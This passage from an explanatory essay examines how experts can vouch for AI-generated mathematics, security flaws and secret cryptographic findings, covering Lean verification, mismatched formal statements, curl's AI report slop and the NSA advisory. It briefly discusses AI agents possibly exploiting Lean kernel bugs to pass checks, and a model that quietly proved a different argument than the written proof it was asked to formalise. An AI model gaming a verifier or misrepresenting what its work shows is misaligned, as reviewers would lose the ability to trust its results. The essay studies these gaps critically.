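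So Lean's acceptance was weaker evidence in July than most people thought, and was much stronger by November. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, which is reassuring, although it is one expert's experience. If an endorser says which kernels and versions she ran, readers can later work out whether a newly discovered bug affects her check.

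### Whether believing Lean is an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematicians should not think they know a theorem until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

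Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses at three, and when they fail, they will understand why it is impossible. If Lean checks the proof instead, the person learns only that it passed, and their picture of circles and lines is no clearer than before.

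Friedman is right that most people who believe a Lean result are trusting others. They have not run the kernel, and even someone who has run it is trusting the people who wrote it. But Hardwig's defence of this kind of trust applies here too, and anyone who applied Friedman's view strictly would also have to give up most of the published theorems that mathematicians cite.

Lean is also an unusually good authority by Goldman's standards, because it has a public track record, which anonymous referees lack. Its developers publish accounts of its failures, and anyone who doubts a proof can rerun the check.

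Friedman's standard is a good one for deciding when to say "I understand." The geometer who ran con-leche should not say that, but she can still vouch that the theorem is correct.

### Proofs that nobody can explain

Terence Tao is concerned about what mathematicians learn. On September 3, five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could contaminate the Navier–Stokes problem "as a source of further advances". He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters have little need for a solution because their computer models already work well. Mathematicians had hoped that solving the problem would also help them make further progress in the field.

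On the day of the Riemann release, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A result about the Euler equations came first because it had a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version, and the Riemann proof came last. By this standard, a proof that nobody can explain is unfinished, even if multiple kernels have accepted it.

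That doesn't make the theorem any less certain. Checking the proof first may even help, because nobody then risks spending years explaining a proof that turns out to be wrong. Johan Commelin's team set a precedent when it finished checking a theorem of Peter Scholze's in 2022. Scholze had asked for the check because he still had doubts about his own proof. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said Lean had been "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

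Something similar began almost immediately with the Riemann proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it. Three mathematicians, including Will Sawin, proposed a public collaboration to write a proof that people can read.

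Tao's worry may still be justified. Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, and mathematicians may have less reason to spend those years now that the theorem is settled. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It explains how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Readers still had to go to the Lean code for those proofs.

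## When the checked theorem is not the claimed one

Suppose the geometer from the tiling example runs a laboratory's Lean code and every kernel accepts it. If the formal statement covers only convex shapes but the announcement covers all shapes, she has good evidence for the narrower theorem and little for the announced one. No kernel can detect this mismatch, so a person has to look for it.

A mistake in a formal statement can make it easier to prove than the intended theorem, so that the laboratory claims more than it has proved. A mistake can also make the statement false, so that an AI system correctly disproves it and people think a true conjecture has been disproved.

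### The zeta function at s = 1

An early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis could have been false because of the value Lean gave the zeta function at s = 1, where the function is undefined. Lean's library fills such gaps with "junk values", such as 0 for 1/0. This is harmless unless a theorem accidentally depends on one.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, call what happened next a "somewhat embarrassing episode". The statement that Loeffler first announced amounted to this:

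If s is not a negative even integer and ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A junk value of 0 at s = 1 would have made this false. Nobody could tell at a glance what the value was, because it came out of a construction in three steps:

1. Define a function Λ₀(s) by an integral that makes sense for every s.
2. Define Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).
3. Multiply Λ(s) by π^(s/2)/Γ(s/2), where Γ is a standard function called the gamma function, to get ζ(s).

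At s = 1, the last fraction in step 2 is 1/0, which Lean replaces with 0. The factor in step 3 equals 1 there, so Lean's ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1. The formal statement would have been false if Λ₀(1) were exactly 1.

After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value Lean assigns to ζ(1) is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. They then proved in Lean that this value is not zero. The original statement had therefore always been equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, though its author did not know that when he announced it.

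If the value had been zero, an AI system could have "disproved the Riemann hypothesis" by working out one number, and every kernel would have correctly accepted the proof. Loeffler and Stoll warned in 2025 that mathematicians might believe a system had settled a conjecture when it had only exploited an oversight in "some mathematically uninteresting corner case".

People noticed this problem because the statement was one line long and famous. By contrast, the company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard says on Xena that the meaning of Axiom's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

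This is better evidence than it may sound, because if someone had defined one of the groups on the list wrongly, the list would probably have been incomplete, and nobody could have proved it complete. But the proof does not rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove. For instance, if the definition of "simple" accidentally left out some groups, the list would have fewer groups to cover.

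### Counting the Lean code in OpenAI's October release

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6 raised the question of fidelity for hundreds of theorems at once. Published figures for how much of the release Lean had checked soon varied widely. The French news article *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) put the share at 22%, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put it at 42%, and Buzzard put it at about 45% in November.

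| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus, October 8 | 162 of 722 (22%) | Manuscripts whose main result Lean has checked |
| Leech and colleagues, October 10 | 42% of 372 (about 156) | Problems with a complete Lean certificate |
| Buzzard on Xena, November 12 | About 45% of 722 (roughly 325) | Papers with some Lean code |
| Buzzard on Xena, November 12 | 290, of which about 38 fall short | Theorems with Lean code, and those whose code does not state the paper's main theorem |

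The two October figures mostly agree. They look different because one is a share of the manuscripts and the other appears to be a share of the problems. Buzzard's are higher partly because he counted any Lean code, whether or not it covered the main result. OpenAI had also said it would add more code over time, and a month had passed. Buzzard's two figures can both be right if several papers share a theorem.

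Under half of the papers came with Lean code, and for about one in eight of the theorems with code, the code did not state the main result. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the remaining 250 or so matched the originals. A week later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". In November Buzzard said that people had still not tested the release systematically, though he had no reason to expect the tests to fail.

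Buzzard's example of a mismatch is paper 194, in which OpenAI presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture. The conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, is that a certain kind of extension never lowers multiplicity, a whole number that measures how badly a shape behaves at a point. The paper covers the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

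Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself. But someone who compiles the code without errors and reports that "Lean has checked the paper on Lech's conjecture" would mislead almost everyone. The rest of the argument still needs to be checked, either by a specialist or with more Lean code. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for another paper in the release, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same shortcoming.

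OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says only that the company is sharing "formalizations of many of the proofs". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". These statements are accurate, but they leave readers to find out which code goes with which theorem. The guide puts a "Lean" badge on every group of papers with a formalisation, and a casual reader could easily take it to mean that Lean has checked the main theorem.

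The warning was justified within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI found a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. It withdrew all three, none of which had Lean code. By October 10 the company had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

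Dependence between papers can be a problem even when nobody has found an error. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's 62-page paper on the problem relies on two other new results from the same release. An expert who had checked every line of the paper could vouch only that its conclusion follows if those results hold.

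The formal statement is sometimes easy to compare with the claimed theorem. One paper in the release proves that the zeta function is never zero where the real part of s is above 7/8, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a number theorist who knows Lean can read it in a few minutes. They would also need to consider s = 1, since its real part is above 7/8, but Loeffler and Stoll had already calculated that Lean's value there is not zero.

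### A valid Lean proof beside an unchecked written one

Even if the formal statement matches the theorem exactly, the Lean proof may not match the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how the two can come to differ when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the right statement. No one checks whether that proof still follows the written one.

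They tried this with a small theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is clearly not negative for these values of x. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, and the code compiled. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

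If OpenAI had tried to put the manuscript with the sign error into Lean, the system might have failed and so exposed the error, or it might have proved the theorem another way and left the error in the manuscript.

The model also changed a correct proof that a certain sum, calculated from a symmetric grid of numbers, is never negative. The written proof first converted the grid to a simpler form. The model skipped this step and showed directly that the sum consists of squares, which is also a correct argument.

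Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and found two differences of this kind. Lemma 8.6 of the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation using the first m + 4 derivatives of a given function. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker.

The difference arises because the written proof sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid of points k, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power. In two dimensions, any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so the written argument looks fine at this step. But Lean did not check the version with the third power, so a reader has to verify it from the written argument.

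The other difference is larger. To show that two solutions of the equations must be identical, the paper bounds an integral that involves the difference in pressure between them. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference in velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply the difference in velocity varies from place to place, and it comes from a different argument. The written proof cites a published theorem for one step, but the Lean proof never uses that theorem. Lean's acceptance is therefore no evidence that the paper cites the theorem correctly, and misquoted theorems were among the most common faults in First Proof.

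Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, only that it still needs the scrutiny any other proof would get. This matters most to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work. She can rely on the Lean version with five extra derivatives, but to use the version with four she has to check the proof in the paper.

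They go too far, though, in suggesting that Lean verification may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 AI-written papers contain a correct proof, 10 a wrong proof of a true theorem, and 20 a wrong proof of a false one. Suppose also that an AI system can find a Lean proof of every true theorem. A Lean proof then rules out the 20 papers with false theorems, so the chance that the written proof is correct rises from 70% to about 88%. It doesn't help a reader tell the remaining 10 wrong proofs from the 70 correct ones.

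Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it has much less bearing on whether a person can compare one lemma with one Lean theorem, as the three of them did. GPT-6 Astra also described both differences after about three minutes' work on each. But the researchers had told it which parts of the proof worried them, and they describe their own checking by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

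As they point out, translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the problem, because somebody would have to check that translation too. It could still be worth doing if the new text replaced the old one, since mathematicians would then have a paper that at least started from a proof known to be valid.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten August results

Someone who wants to vouch for the written proof therefore needs people to read it. Several people did so for the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced on August 1, 2026. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collects 18 reports on the ten chapters, with one to three on each.

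For their audit, the Sienickis read the reports to find out how much each reviewer had checked, and compared them with the Lean code and later research. They did not prove all ten theorems again. They distinguish confirmed errors from unfilled gaps, calculations that the author left out but a reader could supply, and checks too shallow to support a verdict. They also separate the theorem in Lean from the theorem in the manuscript, and both from the achievement OpenAI advertised.

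The reviewers found no confirmed substantive error still standing in any of the main results. Their work varied a good deal, as some of the chapters show.

| Result | What reviewers worked through | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space | The normalisations and signs; one recalculated the main constant, about 0.604 | Many of the detailed estimates |
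| Better bounds for error-correcting codes and packings | The numerical and structural claims | Steps that need specialists in representation theory |
| Counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture, about recovering a group from an algebra built from it | The main construction, in a single report | A second review |
| The difficulty of finding the closest point in a lattice, even approximately | The main argument and its exponents | Some abbreviated calculations |
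| Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside | Enough for two reports to find no confirmed error | Several analytic steps, too compressed for one reviewer to verify |

OpenAI's repository lists a complete Lean proof for the main formal result of each chapter. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can reasonably rely on Lean for the steps in the right-hand column, provided someone has compared the formal statement with the theorem. But Bastounis and colleagues' argument also applies here. A Lean proof of Ehrhart's conjecture supports the theorem but doesn't show that the compressed steps in the manuscript work.

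The Lean files that the Sienickis examined specify Lean 4.32.0, which is older than the release that fixed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. There is no sign that OpenAI's proofs exploit that bug, but an endorser who relies on them should run them again with a newer kernel.

Later research provides further evidence for some results. OpenAI's result is that it is hard to find a lattice point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible, where n is the dimension. Song has proved a stronger theorem, that this remains hard even if the allowed factor is almost n^(1/8). If the definitions and assumptions match, OpenAI's theorem follows from Song's, so it would hold even if OpenAI's own proof contained an error.

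The independent evidence on Connes's conjecture supports a weaker claim than OpenAI's theorem. Zhou, with disclosed help from an OpenAI model, found two different groups that produce the same algebra, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's theorem provides infinitely many such groups. An expert who has read only Zhou's paper can vouch that the conjecture is false, but not that OpenAI's theorem is true.

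Reviewers can also check the wrong statement. In the chapter on quantum games, an early review by the Sienickis found what looked like a serious error. The manuscript had a bar over a symbol to show that a player failed, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula referred to success instead. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and even led to a counterexample, but OpenAI had never written that formula. The Sienickis withdrew the objection after looking at the original page.

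They recorded the mistake openly, which makes the audit more credible, but they are not independent judges of the reports because they organised the project and took part in the reviews. They also used generative AI to help write and check the article. The eighteen reports did not necessarily come from eighteen independent reviewers. The audit is best read as a guide to which parts of the proofs people have examined, and it is more useful for this than a joint statement that all ten results are correct.

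### Sentences an endorser could sign

The geometer could truthfully sign each of these statements, provided she had done the reading or run the code that it mentions:

- **The early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis:** "Lean's statement matches the Riemann hypothesis except possibly at s = 1, where I do not know Lean's value for the zeta function."
- **The current version, which excludes s = 1:** "I have compared Mathlib's statement with the Riemann hypothesis, and they mean the same thing."
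- **Lech's conjecture:** "I compiled the Lean code for paper 194, and it proves Corollary 5.4. I have not checked the proof of Lech's conjecture."
- **A manuscript in the October release without Lean code:** "OpenAI has posted a proof of this theorem. I have not checked it, and I do not know whether anyone outside the company has."
- **Navier–Stokes:** "Lean has checked a proof that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force, so I believe the theorem. I have not checked the written proof."
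- **Ehrhart's volume conjecture:** "OpenAI lists a complete Lean proof, which I have not run. Two reviews found no confirmed error in the written proof, but one reviewer could not verify every step."
- **The ten August results together:** "Reviewers have examined all ten written proofs to different depths, and I know of no confirmed error in a main result. They have not reconstructed every proof."

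## Vouching for software flaws found by AI

A software flaw is in one way easier to vouch for than a theorem, because anyone with a copy of the program can watch it crash. But people who report a vulnerability also claim that an attacker could cause the crash and that the harm would matter, and judging those claims takes knowledge of the software.

### How a report becomes an accepted flaw

The finder usually reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, so that they can fix it before attackers learn of it. A good report includes a reproducer. The maintainers run it and decide whether the flaw is a security problem, a step known as triage. They then rate its severity, release a fix and publish a notice with an identifier, usually a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue of such flaws.

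| Step | What it establishes | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Someone suspects a flaw | Nobody yet |
| Reproducer | The software misbehaves on this input | Anyone who can run it on their own copy |
| Triage | The misbehaviour is a fault that an attacker could cause | Someone who knows the code and how people use it |
| Severity rating | How much harm an attacker could do | Someone who knows the code and where it runs |
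| Fix | The misbehaviour stops | Anyone can run the reproducer again, but finding related faults takes knowledge of the code |
| Public identifier | Whoever assigns the numbers has accepted the report | Anyone can look it up, but this doesn't test the flaw |

A reproducer can work perfectly when there is no vulnerability. A program may crash whenever its owner gives it a damaged settings file, but if nobody else can supply the file, no attacker gains anything. An AI system may also copy one function out of a large program and write a test that crashes the copy. If the full program never gives the function that input, the test doesn't show that the program is vulnerable. Somebody who knows the code has to notice such mistakes, which are much like proving the wrong theorem.

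Some projects, including curl, assign their own CVE numbers, so a number from one of them records the maintainers' decision and is not a second check on it.

### False and useful reports at curl

The free program curl transfers data over the internet, and billions of devices contain it or its library. From 2019 until January 2026, the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities, giving out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones.

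Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments largely because of false reports. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. In mid-2025, Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of the reports were AI "slop", text that looked like a security report but described no real problem. Three or four members of a small team had to look at each report, for half an hour to several hours.

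If three people each spend an hour on every report, finding one real vulnerability takes 20 hours of work when 15% of reports are real and 60 hours when 5% are. The maintainers could not screen out the false reports by their writing, because they were fluent and used the right technical terms.

AI tools were also finding real faults in curl by then. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of suspected faults he had found with such tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and Stenberg publicly credited both Rogers and the tools. By April 2026 Stenberg was reporting less slop, but he was receiving large numbers of reports, many of them so good that he spent hours a day on them.

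In early 2025, a curl maintainer could reasonably assume that an AI-written report was probably wrong. A year later, a maintainer who still assumed this would have thrown away real vulnerabilities. Maintainers can run a reproducer to test a report, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### What people had checked in Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The company said the model had already found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

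People had checked far fewer. Anthropic paid professional security contractors to validate the most serious reports before it sent them to maintainers. At the time of the announcement, it gave figures for 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of these and was within one level in 98%.

The contractors' ratings matched the model's exactly in about 176 of the 198 reports. If the 198 had been a random sample, the rate for all the model's reports would probably lie between 85% and 93%. But Anthropic had sent the contractors the most severe findings, so readers can infer little about the rest from this figure. Agreement is also easier to reach when most of the reports in a sample deserve the same rating, and it is weaker evidence if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own. The contractors were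 qualified, and Anthropic had an interest in accurate reports, since maintainers would soon have complained about bad ones. Still, readers had only Anthropic's summary of what the contractors found.

Outsiders could not test most of the claims. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic made the announcement, and publishing details of the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic's partners, which included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, could look for flaws in their own software. Their public statements were mostly about how capable the model was and how urgently defenders needed such tools, and none certified the total of thousands of flaws. Partners can vouch for the model's capability and the need for such tools from experience, though Anthropic was also giving them free use of the model.

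Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, a later account of other work with Mythos Preview, says the model's launch showed that it could "find and exploit" vulnerabilities on its own. The research group Epoch AI assessed those two abilities separately when it reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much the model improved on existing ways of finding them.

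Skill at exploiting software flaws is easier to measure than skill at finding them, because an attempt against a test system either works or fails. A count of flaws found means little without the number of false alarms and the number of flaws an older model or a human team would have found for the same money. An expert who called Mythos Preview "a leap in hacking ability" had good grounds for saying so about exploitation, but a reader could easily have thought the remark also covered finding flaws.

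### Two cryptographic results that Anthropic published

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. A weakness in it can affect millions of programs at once, even if their programmers made no mistakes.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

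Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK and AES attacks needed different kinds of check. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could give people the code and let them see it recover keys. The AES attack saves effort in a subtler way, which is harder to confirm by running code. A Lean proof can help, but Green points out that experts then have to check the formal statement.

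### Two weeks of early access

Anthropic's next results concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems underlie the main standards in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publishing them.

Rumours spread in the meantime. On November 29, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had launched. Its 21 named members serve in a personal capacity and include Green and several leading lattice specialists.

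Scott Aaronson wrote about the main result on November 30, a few hours before its release. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he explained what it would mean for post-quantum cryptography, but said he was assuming it was correct. Later that day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) added that the new algorithm needs a quantum computer, and that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current standards.

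The group also explained why an attack could be a major theoretical advance and still be useless in practice. The attack's advantage appears as n, the size of each component of the system, grows. The standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. The group expected others to improve the attack, and said nobody yet knew whether improvements would threaten real systems. On December 1 the security company Trail of Bits reached the same practical conclusion. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) wrote that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

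One part of the group's assessment relied on Anthropic's word. The company said it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the less structured type of lattice. CIRG counted this, together with some of Anthropic's theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that systems based on the less structured type are secure. But how much a failed search shows depends on the effort put into it, so the group asked laboratories to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how hard they had worked on each.

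### The findings that remain secret

On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, urged the owners of classified systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It mentioned discoveries, other than the lattice results, that AI companies had disclosed to the government.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They did not name an algorithm. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

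The next day, Axios reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their progress. These private discussions had begun in the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The table shows what some of the people and bodies who commented appear to have known.

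| Who | What they had seen | What they vouched for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings | The weaknesses exist and are not an immediate threat |
| US security agencies | Whatever the companies disclosed | The discoveries affect some cryptography in use, with no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | A briefing, whose contents he did not disclose | It is "a big deal", and people should assume that it concerns RSA and elliptic curves |
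| NIST, the US standards body | Anthropic's lattice research; unclear whether it saw more | The post-quantum standards are still secure |
| Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer | The NSA's published advice | Certain elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker" than people thought |
| CIRG, in its November assessment | The lattice papers | Nothing about the secret findings |

RSA and elliptic curves are the two older families of methods behind most encryption on the web. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of these reactions, including Prince's, and quotes a news report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

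It is reasonable to believe that the companies found something. They would look foolish if they had alarmed the world's governments over nothing, and the NSA employs many mathematicians who could have checked. An agency that breaks codes also has some reason to keep a useful weakness quiet, which makes its public warning more credible. But the US agencies said they made their assessment "in consultation with" the companies, and did not say whether anyone in government had reproduced the results. The companies also did not say that they had both found the same weakness, which would be close to an independent replication.

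Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice on the day it appeared. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had prompted the warning with their own work. The advice was to upgrade, which a company can support without having seen the mathematics.

### What cryptographers can say without access

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA told people to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, which includes popular 256-bit curves such as P-256. The agency still allowed RSA as a stopgap. It also did not mention any big advance in building quantum computers, so Valsorda inferred that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers.

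This is a skilled plausibility judgement, which Valsorda presented as reading between the lines. Its weak point is that the NSA's list gives examples of algorithms its existing rules do not approve, so P-256 would have been on such a list even if nobody had found a new attack. His case is stronger because the agency also accepted a combined method it had previously advised against, which suggests it was in a hurry.

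Other evidence soon supported this. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than other people. By December 7, *The New York Times* had also named elliptic curves as a concern. Readers cannot tell how many separate sources these reports rely on, or whether any of those sources had simply read Valsorda.

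Companies' actions are harder to fake than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years early. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that Cloudflare also moved its target from 2029 to 2027 and that the Chrome browser will stop trusting one important type of P-256 key in March. Anyone will be able to see whether these changes happen. They show that the companies take the warning seriously, but most had planned to upgrade eventually and may just be following the NSA's advice.

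A cryptographer without access to the findings could say so and still recommend replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, because large quantum computers would break both anyway. That recommendation is useful, and it would hold even if the laboratories had made a mistake.

Soghoian writes that academic cryptographers have said little about the secret findings and that, as he understands it, those who know about them have promised not to talk. If they broke that promise, they might lose access to the most important event of their careers. A reader therefore can't take their silence as agreement or doubt.

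Outsiders may also find it hard to repeat the discovery. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, describes new restrictions on Anthropic's models in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), dated December 8. Customers may no longer use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, even if they are in the company's verification programme for security work. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may also block some legitimate research in number theory and complexity theory. Grubbs worries mainly about the future of academic cryptography, but the restrictions also make it harder to check the laboratories' claims.

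### Goldwasser on disclosure and research

Accounts conflict on the government's restrictions. VandeHei reports that the administration asked laboratories to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA had already shut the research down. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed such reports on December 8.

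A few days earlier, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to repair systems in use, but distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography has become trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical idea will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

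The argument is strong against a long ban on research but weaker against a short pause, which could give people time to upgrade even if rivals eventually make the same discovery. The article discloses that Goldwasser has a business interest, as she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

She is careful about what she vouches for. She assesses the published lattice results herself, but for the secret findings she reports the authorities' view that there is no immediate and widespread threat. In their joint statement the next day, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her on the dangers of slowing research. Her name appeared close to their claims about the weaknesses, so a hurried reader might think she had confirmed them, when she had endorsed a policy. The companies also announced safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, which fits her position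 less well.

### What a confidential check could add

Soghoian proposes that the government brief cryptographers and allow them to talk. The lattice results show that this can work. Named specialists saw the papers early, kept the details private for two weeks, and then explained what the attack could and could not do. With the secret findings, specialists would have to stay silent about the method for longer, so readers would have to trust their verdict without being able to test the reasons for it.

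Some checks would not require a laboratory to reveal its method. An outside expert could create a new key at a reduced size and ask the laboratory to recover it, and anyone could confirm the answer. But a laboratory with huge data centres might recover a small key by brute force, so the expert would also need to see how much computing it had used. Even after a success at a reduced size, people could still disagree about whether the method would work on full-sized keys.

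Publishing a hash would add much less. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and someone who publishes one can later prove that they had the text at the time. Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on the lattice work, posted a hash of the paper's title before its release. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono then worked out the title by having AI models guess likely ones until one matched. A long document would be much harder to guess, but its hash would still show only that the document existed, not that any proof in it was correct.

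A confidential check would help most in judging how serious the weaknesses are. Suppose a reader is already 95% sure that they exist but sees only a 30% chance that anyone could use them against real systems within two years. Suppose also that the specialist, like the one who checked the tiling proof, confirms 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If he confirms that the weaknesses exist, the reader's probability rises from 95% to about 99%, which would hardly change what anyone does. If he confirms that attackers could use them within two years, that probability rises from 30% to about 80%. If he concludes that they could not, it falls to about 2%.

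The reader can make that last update only if the specialist is free to publish an unwelcome answer. If the laboratories or the NSA could block it, his silence might mean that he disagreed, that he had not finished or that nobody had asked him. The specialists would therefore need to announce beforehand who they are, which question they will answer, when they will answer it, and that they will publish their verdict whatever it is.

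## Vouching for scientific claims that need an experiment

A cryptographer can test a secret attack by making up a key and asking the laboratory to recover it. A chemist has no equally quick test for a claim that an AI system has made a new material. She needs a sample, the instruments and perhaps months of work, and she still has to interpret the results.

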